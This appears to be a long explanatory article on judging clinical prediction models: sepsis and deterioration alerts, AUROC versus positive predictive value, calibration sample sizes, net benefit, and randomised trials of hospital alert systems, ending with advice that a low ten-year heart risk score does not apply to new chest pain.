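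They also blame length of stay, which had a median of 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it. That contrast exaggerates the problem because the 6.8 days include treatment after sepsis began, and 72% of the cases began within the first 12 hours.

The counting method probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.86 to 0.62. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so giving higher scores in the first hours, when sepsis is most common, didn't raise the model's result. Dutta and colleagues, who tested a locally trained copy of the same model, found a much smaller drop, from 0.89 per stay to 0.84 for individual scores with an eight-hour horizon.

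Tuttle and colleagues recommend that researchers more routinely report prediction-level results alongside patient-level ones, particularly for models that send repeated alerts. They accept that neither is enough alone. A patient-level PPV is useful when staff respond once per stay, such as by putting the patient on a watch list. To decide whether to go to a bedside right away, a nurse needs the prediction-level PPV.

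### Epic Sepsis Model version 2 in four health systems

In the largest test of version 2, Wong and colleagues analysed 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems after each had started using the model. About 3.3% of the stays included sepsis. Each system had tuned the model on its own records, and the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases. The table gives patient-level results.

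| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| Alert threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 did better than the first version at every site. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%.

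Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions over three horizons. Because the model, scores and patients stay the same, this comparison isolates the effect of a shorter horizon unusually well. The ranges cover the four sites.

| Prediction horizon | AUROC | PPV | Alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours | 0.75–0.86 | 2–4% | 24–69 |
| 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 3–5% | 21–35 |
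| Rest of the stay | 0.72–0.83 | 13–26% | 4–8 |

At every site, the model ranked patients better over four hours than over the rest of the stay, but a much smaller share of its four-hour alerts were correct.

Wong and colleagues describe the 12-hour figures as 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis caught, but they are actually alerts per true alert. One patient can set off several true alerts in 12 hours, so unless alerts were silenced, staff would handle more than that for each patient with sepsis.

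The sites differed partly because of how long patients stayed. Prediction-level specificity with a four-hour horizon was 96% at both Michigan and MetroHealth, but patient-level specificity was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. Michigan's patients had more than eight times as many scores, which gave them many more chances of a false alarm.

AUROC also depends on the kind of patient. It was higher at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one hospital group, with an eight-hour AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency patients range from the barely ill to the dying, which makes them easier to rank than intensive care patients, nearly all of whom have abnormal vital signs.

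Wong and colleagues measured lead times from the first score above the threshold, which can make them look generous. Patient A's alert at hour 8, for example, would count as 34 hours of warning. Long stays allow more time for an early alert that has little to do with the later sepsis, which may be why Michigan and Oregon have the longest lead times. The Oregon figure is also doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives the same median and range for the time from arrival to sepsis. The median lead time before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

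The 60% sensitivity is also too high for sepsis as a whole. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they count as missed, sensitivity falls to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

Finally, staff could see the alerts during the study. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the sepsis definition, and those orders could cause the prediction to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which is somewhat reassuring, but all four sites had already been using alerts from version 1.

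### Silencing repeat alerts

Hospitals often reduce the alert burden by silencing a patient's alerts for some time after the first one. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the number of alerts fell substantially, but positive predictive value stayed low.

Among the five patients, an eight-hour silence after each alert cuts the 16 alerts to nine. Two of these are correct, so PPV rises only from 19% to 22%. A 12-hour silence leaves only six alerts, but patient A's early false alarms suppress the useful ones. A's alerts come at hours 8, 20 and 32, and none falls in the eight hours before sepsis.

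Tuttle and colleagues suspect that this happened in their data, where silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. This drop may exaggerate the harm of silencing if the analysis treated silenced scores as negative. After a correct alert at noon, it would then count the next several hours of the same warning as misses, even though staff already knew about the patient.

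*Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) reports the opposite result for a model that predicts high blood pressure within 24 hours. Silencing removed 52% of unwanted alarms without missing any more events. But the study counted repeats of a correct alarm as unwanted, so silencing could remove many alarms without missing additional events. High readings were also common, making up about 14% of the data.

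How long a system should silence alarms depends on how quickly patients' conditions change. The circulatory failure system, built for intensive care, silences them for only 30 minutes, or less if the patient has an episode and recovers.

### What a fair report contains

Van Calster and colleagues point out that no AUROC, however high, shows that a model is useful. For a short-horizon model, readers also need the following.

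- The prediction horizon and the minimum lead time. If staff need at least four hours to act, only one of the 16 alerts in the five-patient example came in time, and PPV falls to 6%.
- The base rate, counted in the same way as the PPV. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of the Michigan stays that Wong and colleagues analysed, but their other figures imply that it followed only about 0.5% of individual scores within 12 hours.
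- The PPV and alert burden at the threshold staff will use. Romero-Brufau and colleagues suggest giving the number of alerts per day for every 100 patients. In their invented example, a score with an AUROC of 0.93 produces 16 a day and one with an AUROC of 0.88 produces six, in exchange for somewhat lower sensitivity.
- Calibration at the low probabilities where most predictions lie. On a plot with axes that run from 0 to 100%, risks of 0.02% and 0.04% look identical.
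- A comparison with a simple baseline, such as age and sex or the latest vital signs.

Average calibration errors can also mislead when events are rare. Dutta and colleagues report an error of 0.05 for Sepsis-3, but only 2.9% of the stays included sepsis. Under the usual definition of calibration error, a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a smaller error, 0.029. Epic's scores aren't meant as probabilities (a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk), so the poor result is unsurprising.

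A simple baseline can be hard to beat. Edelson and colleagues compared several scores, including the National Early Warning Score, which staff can work out without a computer. At thresholds that gave each score a sensitivity of about 51%, the National Early Warning Score had a positive predictive value of 9.5%, compared with 6.3% for the Epic Deterioration Index. The best machine-learning score reached 17.3%, so a more complex model can do better, but a hospital needs this comparison to know whether the model it bought does.

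The obvious baseline for a forecast a few minutes ahead is the current reading. The Hypotension Prediction Index is a commercial model that warns anaesthetists during surgery that a patient's mean blood pressure may fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a review, cites a pooled AUROC of 0.89 for predictions 5 to 15 minutes ahead. It also cites a study of 100 patients in which the index had a rank correlation of 0.99 with their blood pressure at the same moment. The index therefore put patients in almost the same order as the blood pressure already shown on the monitor. The review attributes this to the developers having used the outcome to select their training data.

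The index may still help patients. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) note in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* that randomised trials found significantly less hypotension when the index was used. But an ordinary alarm set a little above 65 mmHg might do the same.

Full reporting can make a model look unimpressive. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) reports that an alert rule caught 96 of 589 episodes of low blood pressure (16.3%). The rule gave a false alert about every four hours, 14% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning was six minutes. The paper says these figures don't support a claim of reliable early warning.

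### Telling a weekly risk of 0.02% from 0.04%

Calibration is the hardest item on the list to check when events are rare. Suppose a model gives people like the 58-year-old a weekly heart attack risk of 0.02%, but the true risk is 0.04%.

Among 10,000 such people, researchers would expect two heart attacks in a week if the model is right and four if the true risk is double the prediction. Chance can easily hide that difference, because four or more heart attacks would still occur in about one week in seven if the model is right, and two or fewer would occur in about one week in four if the risk is double.

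With 60,000 people, the expected number of heart attacks is 12 if the model is right and 24 if the risk is double. If researchers treat 20 or more heart attacks as evidence of an error, they have only about a 2% chance of rejecting a correct model and an 82% chance of detecting a doubled risk. They would need only about 100 people to tell a ten-year risk of 10% from 20% with the same reliability.

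Measuring the size of an error takes more data than detecting a large one. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give a formula for the number of people needed to estimate the ratio of observed to expected events. With $p$ for the base rate and $SE$ for the standard error of the ratio's logarithm, it is

$$N = \frac{1-p}{p \times SE^2}$$

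The formula follows from the variance of the event count. Among $N$ people, the number of events has mean $Np$ and variance $Np(1-p)$. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives $(1-p)/(Np)$, which is approximately $SE^2$, and solving for $N$ gives the required sample size. For a rare event, $1-p$ is almost 1, so the required number of events is about $1/SE^2$ whatever the horizon. Estimating the ratio to within about 20% either way means an $SE$ of 0.1, which requires about 100 events.

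A calibration curve, which compares predicted and observed risk across the whole range of predictions, needs still more data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite a rule of thumb of at least 200 events and 200 non-events.

| Aim | People needed, ten-year risk of 10% | People needed, weekly risk of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the true risk is double | 100 | 60,000 |
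| Estimate the observed-to-expected ratio to within about 20% | 900 | 500,000 |
| Record 200 events for a calibration curve | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

Riley and colleagues warn that the rule of thumb can be too low. For a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, they calculated that a proper check needed 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated. They also simulated 100 studies, each testing a perfectly calibrated version of that model on 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies by chance alone.

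The weekly figures are easier to reach if each person supplies many weeks. About 1,150 people followed for a year provide 60,000 person-weeks. But this many person-weeks is enough to check only the average risk. A weekly forecast is useful only if it is higher in dangerous weeks than in others, so researchers have to check the dangerous weeks separately from the others.

The imaginary wristband gives a weekly risk of about 1 in 620 after an alarm and 1 in 22,300 without one. Detecting a doubling of the risk after an alarm would take about 7,400 weeks with an alarm, or 74,000 person-weeks in all, because about a tenth of weeks have one. Detecting a doubling of the risk without an alarm would take about 300,000 person-weeks, or 5,700 people wearing the device for a year. That is feasible for a wristband, but a forecast based on a weekly blood test would require 300,000 blood tests.

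## How certain must a forecast be before anyone acts on it?

Suppose enough people have worn the wristband for researchers to be confident that an alarm means a 1 in 620 risk of a heart attack this week. Whether a doctor should act on the alarm still depends on what the doctor can offer, because a risk too small to justify an operation may easily justify a phone call.

### The threshold probability

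Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on someone who would otherwise have the event, and $H$ the harm of acting on someone who would not. For a patient with risk $p$, the expected benefit is $pB$ and the expected harm is $(1-p)H$. Acting does more good than harm when $pB > (1-p)H$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which acting makes sense. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. *Decision curve analysis revisited* treats the threshold as a personal judgement because a patient who dreads surgery may weigh these harms differently from the surgeon.

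The benefit $B$ depends on how well the action works. A drug that prevents one heart attack in five has a fifth of the benefit of a drug that prevents them all, so if their side effects are the same, its threshold is almost five times as high.

Statins suit a ten-year forecast because they are cheap and serious side effects are rare. The usual English threshold of 10% implies that it is worth treating nine people who would not have had a heart attack or stroke in order to treat one who would. Doctors don't need to know when the event would come, because patients take statins continuously for years.

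Most things a doctor could do about one risky week are far more burdensome per person. If a hospital admitted everyone with a wristband alarm for a week, it would use 620 beds, or 4,340 bed-days, for each heart attack on the ward. Admission might not prevent the heart attack, although staff would treat it sooner. At a risk of 1 in 620, an action is worthwhile only if its benefit is more than 619 times its harm. A message about heart attack symptoms might meet that threshold, but an invasive test that threads a tube into the coronary arteries almost certainly would not, because it occasionally causes a heart attack or stroke.

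An implanted defibrillator is even less suited to a one-week forecast. It requires surgery, can give painful shocks by mistake and stays in the body for years, so it makes sense for patients whose risk will also last for years.

### Net benefit

The same reasoning can show whether a model's alarms do more good than harm overall. Each true positive (TP) gains $B$ and each false positive (FP) costs $H$, so the total is $\text{TP} \times B - \text{FP} \times H$. Dividing by $B$ and by the number of people, $n$, gives the net benefit. At the threshold probability $p_t$, the ratio $H/B$ equals $p_t/(1-p_t)$, so

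$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{\text{FP}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

A net benefit of 0.002 is equivalent to finding two true cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of zero. A decision curve plots the model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of acting on everyone and on nobody. *Decision curve analysis*, which dates the method to 2006, uses two prostate cancer models to show why the method is useful. One model had the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, and a doctor couldn't choose between the models from those two facts alone.

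In its internal test, the ventricular tachycardia model raised about 139 true alarms and 991 false ones among 43,777 recordings.

| Threshold probability | False alarms that cancel out one true alarm | Net benefit of acting on alarms | Net benefit of acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.0032 | 0.0035 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.0029 | −0.0056 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0020 | −0.048 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.24 |

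A threshold of 5% might suit a phone call and a review of the patient's drugs. A threshold of 20% might suit a hospital admission, but at that level the same alarms do more harm than good. Net benefit is positive only when the threshold is below the model's PPV, the share of its alarms that are true, which is 12.3%. If an action is almost harmless, it's better to offer it to everyone than to wait for an alarm.

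These figures are all for one fixed alarm setting. A hospital planning an expensive response could raise the setting so that fewer alarms went off and a larger share of them were true, and a proper decision curve adjusts the setting at every threshold. The formula also assumes that someone responds to the alarm and that the response works, but the ventricular tachycardia study tested neither assumption.

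### Trials of hospital alerts

The clearest evidence that such forecasts can save lives comes from a randomised trial of 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. The trial, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested a model that uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of death. If a patient in the alert group scored higher than 95% of a reference population, the doctor received a report and a warning. The model also scored the control group, but doctors did not see those results until the trial ended, according to *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*.

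| | Alert group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged as high risk | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Deaths within 90 days, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 16% | 23% |

The hazard ratio for death was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99, which only just excludes no effect. Flagged patients received more intensive care in the alert group than in the control group. Their rate of cardiac death was 0.2% in the alert group and 2.4% in the control group, but at this trial's size that is only one or two deaths against about 16.

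Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the study, suggested in the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) that the result might owe more to the extra time clinicians spent with some patients than to the predictions. But the predictions determined which patients got that time, and in the control group, flagged patients were about nine times as likely to die as the rest. Several of the researchers could profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals, so a trial by an independent team would be valuable.

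*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, less encouraging trial from the same hospital group, in which doctors received ECG alerts for hospital patients whose hearts might be pumping weakly. The alerts made no difference to deaths (4.3% in one group and 4.5% in the other) or to the number of heart ultrasound scans. They may have saved no lives because they did not lead doctors to order more scans.

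*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger effect. CONCERN estimates the risk of deterioration from how often and when nurses check a patient. Such inputs would normally count as label leakage, but CONCERN includes them by design, to pass the nurse's worry on to the rest of the team.

The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the score or continue as usual, and compared 60,893 hospital stays. The adjusted hazard ratio for death was 0.644 (95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). In the units with the score, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%. The extra transfers may be how the system saved lives, but counting them as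 failures would have made CONCERN look harmful.

Other trials found no benefit. In 2014, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* compared sending alerts to a rapid response team with hiding them. Among 571 patients, 17.8% of the alert group and 18.2% of the control group moved to intensive care. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (2026), Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues displayed patients' changing risk scores in an 85-bed heart ward. Over 10,422 visits, the display did not change the main outcome, the number of hours patients spent free of serious deterioration.

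The scores on that ward were informative, since patients with a large spike stayed in hospital twice as long on average. But the trial did not require staff to respond in any particular way. Clinicians also moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with the display, and tended to move sicker patients into them. This weakened the randomisation, so the trial is poor evidence that such displays can't work.

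The largest recent sepsis trial, SCREEN, tested an alert based on a simple bedside rule instead of a machine-learning forecast. It covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The researchers switched on the alert in five wards at a time, in random order. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. Doctors ordered fluids about twice as often within 12 hours of a visible alert as after a hidden one.

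### TREWS and the missing control group

TREWS is a machine-learning system that monitors hospital patients for sepsis. Adams and colleagues published its main deployment study in 2022, covering about 590,000 patients at five American hospitals. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's adjusted risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than when no one confirmed it in that time.

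That comparison is between fast and slow responses to TREWS. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, point out that the study had no control group without the system. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards, or when a patient has an obvious and treatable infection, and those patients might do better anyway. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, but could adjust only for what the records contained.

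A 2026 study of cardiac arrest alerts, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has the same weakness. It reports arrests in 1.06% of flagged patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours (about 15 arrests) and in 2.07% of the others (about 31). A patient who had an arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone could respond, would presumably count in the group without a response, which would make responding look more effective than it is. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a randomised trial of such an alert, which should avoid this problem.

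All of these systems monitor patients already in hospital. None of the trials tested a forecast of heart attacks in people who feel well.

### Trials of ten-year scores

Trials have also tested whether giving people, or their doctors, a ten-year score helps. A Cochrane review by Karmali and colleagues (2017) pooled 41 trials with 194,035 participants. In the three trials that counted cardiovascular events, 5.4% of people in the score groups had one, compared with 5.3% in the usual-care groups (risk ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.08).

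The scores led doctors to start or increase cholesterol drugs for more patients, 15.7% compared with 10.7% of those without a score. If the drugs cut each person's risk by 22%, treating another 5 people in 100 would lower the number of events by only about 1%, too small a change for these trials to detect. The null result therefore suggests that providing a score achieves little without further effort to get people treated. It doesn't show that the scores are wrong or that statins don't work.

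The Danish Inter99 trial shows a similar limit when the response is lifestyle advice. Jørgensen and colleagues (2014) invited 11,629 people aged 30 to 60 for a risk assessment, followed by up to five years of advice for those who needed it. After ten years, heart disease was as common among them as among 47,987 people who were not invited. About half of those invited attended, and advice is a weaker treatment than a daily drug.

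### When a prevented event counts as a false alarm

If a doctor acts on an alarm and prevents the event, an evaluation will count the alarm as false because no event followed it. If doctors prevented every event a system predicted, its positive predictive value (PPV) would be zero.

The Taiwanese ECG trial shows the size of this effect. An analyst with only the alert group's records would calculate the model's PPV as 16%, compared with 23% in the control group, although the forecasts were just as good in both groups. Sensitivity would also appear to fall, from about 46% to 40%, because the deaths that the alerts prevented were all among flagged patients.

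The same thing happens more slowly to ten-year scores. Suppose a score correctly gives 1,000 people a 10% risk of a heart attack without treatment, and 500 of them start a statin soon afterwards. If the statin lowers their risk by 22%, about 89 people will have a heart attack instead of 100, and the score will seem to overestimate risk by 12%.

Correcting the score to match the 89 would give the next patient like these a risk of 8.9%, because earlier patients had taken statins. That is below the usual English threshold, so the new patient might go without one. Doctors also prescribe more statins to people with high scores, so treatment lowers risk most at the top of the range and makes the score look worse at ranking people.

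Running a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did with Epic's sepsis model, prevents its alerts from changing the outcome. Doctors still treat patients on their own judgement, so a silent test measures risk under ordinary care. Randomising who gets the alerts also makes it possible to test whether acting on them helps, by comparing outcomes between the groups, while the control group shows how accurate the forecasts are. SCREEN combined silent testing with randomisation. Its software kept recording alerts on the control wards without showing them to staff, according to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*.

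Researchers can't withhold statins from a population for ten years, so they have to estimate untreated risk from the data they have. Excluding people who already take a statin, or using the drug as an input as PREVENT does, accounts for treatment at the start of the study but not for treatment that begins later. One solution is to stop each person's follow-up when they start a statin and give more weight to similar people who did not. This works only if the records contain the reasons doctors prescribed the drug. Alternatively, researchers can take the drug's effect from trials. If a statin multiplies the hazard by 0.78, dividing the hazard observed on treatment by 0.78 estimates the hazard without the drug.

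A risk score can be right for a doctor deciding whether to start a statin but wrong for a hospital planning how many heart attack beds it will need. The doctor needs the risk without treatment, while the hospital needs the risk under the care people will actually receive.

### Alarm fatigue and needless treatment

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to ignore alarms or respond more slowly after many false ones. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) cites false alarms from the current National Early Warning Score as a contributor. In the cardiac arrest study, where responding was optional, staff reassessed or treated only 48% of flagged patients within 24 hours. Fatigue may not be the reason, since a clinician can look at an alert and sensibly decide to do nothing.

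Alarm fatigue can make a more sensitive model less useful. Suppose a model catches 60% of cases and staff respond to 80% of its alarms, so they reach 48% of cases. If the hospital lowers the alarm threshold to catch 80% of cases, and the extra false alarms cut the response rate to 40%, staff reach only 32%. The net benefit formula leaves out this effect because it gives every false alarm the same weight, regardless of how false alarms change staff responses to true ones.

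When staff do respond, the treatment can harm people who didn't need it. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, which reports the SCREEN trial, notes possible overuse of antibiotics, more kidney replacement therapy and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that can take over after antibiotics. Deaths still fell overall, so the benefits in that trial seem to have outweighed these harms.

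When the event is rarer, acting on every alarm might do more harm than good. Suppose all of the roughly 100,000 people with a wristband alarm in one week had an invasive heart test that caused a serious complication in one person in 1,000. The tests would cause about 100 complications. Even if they led to treatment that prevented half of the 162 heart attacks in this group, that would be only 81 prevented, and the same would happen again the following week.

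### New chest pain and a low score

A forecast can also harm people by reassuring them. The wristband misses a fifth of heart attacks, and a wearer with chest pain might wait at home because no alarm has gone off. A low ten-year score carries the same danger if the patient or a doctor takes it to mean that a heart attack this week is impossible.

Someone without symptoms whose ten-year risk is 3% has a risk of about 1 in 17,000 in an average week. According to the 2021 American guideline on chest pain, about 5% of people who go to an emergency department with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a closely related emergency. Even if the rate were a tenth of that in people with low risk scores, it would be 1 in 200, or about 85 times the weekly risk without symptoms.

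The threshold for checking is also very low, because an ECG and a blood test for troponin do almost no harm, and finding a blocked artery early can save the patient's life. The ECG and the blood may already show damage, which gives doctors evidence they couldn't get from forecasting software a week earlier. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial of 43,234 patients in which software that recognised major heart attacks on ECGs cut emergency patients' median time from arrival to opening the artery from 96 minutes to 82.

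Under the guideline, it is reasonable to send patients home without urgent heart tests if their 30-day risk of death or a major cardiac event is below 1%. Doctors judge that risk from the patient's symptoms, ECG, troponin, history and age, and a ten-year risk score can't replace that assessment.

A doctor should tell a patient with a low ten-year risk score that the score doesn't apply to new chest pain. If the pain is happening now and lasts more than a few minutes, or comes with sweating, breathlessness, or discomfort in the arm or jaw, the patient should call an ambulance and not drive. If the pain has passed, they still need an urgent assessment. It would help to say this when first giving the score: "About 3 in 100 people like you will have a heart attack in the next ten years. If you get chest pain, ignore this number and call for help."
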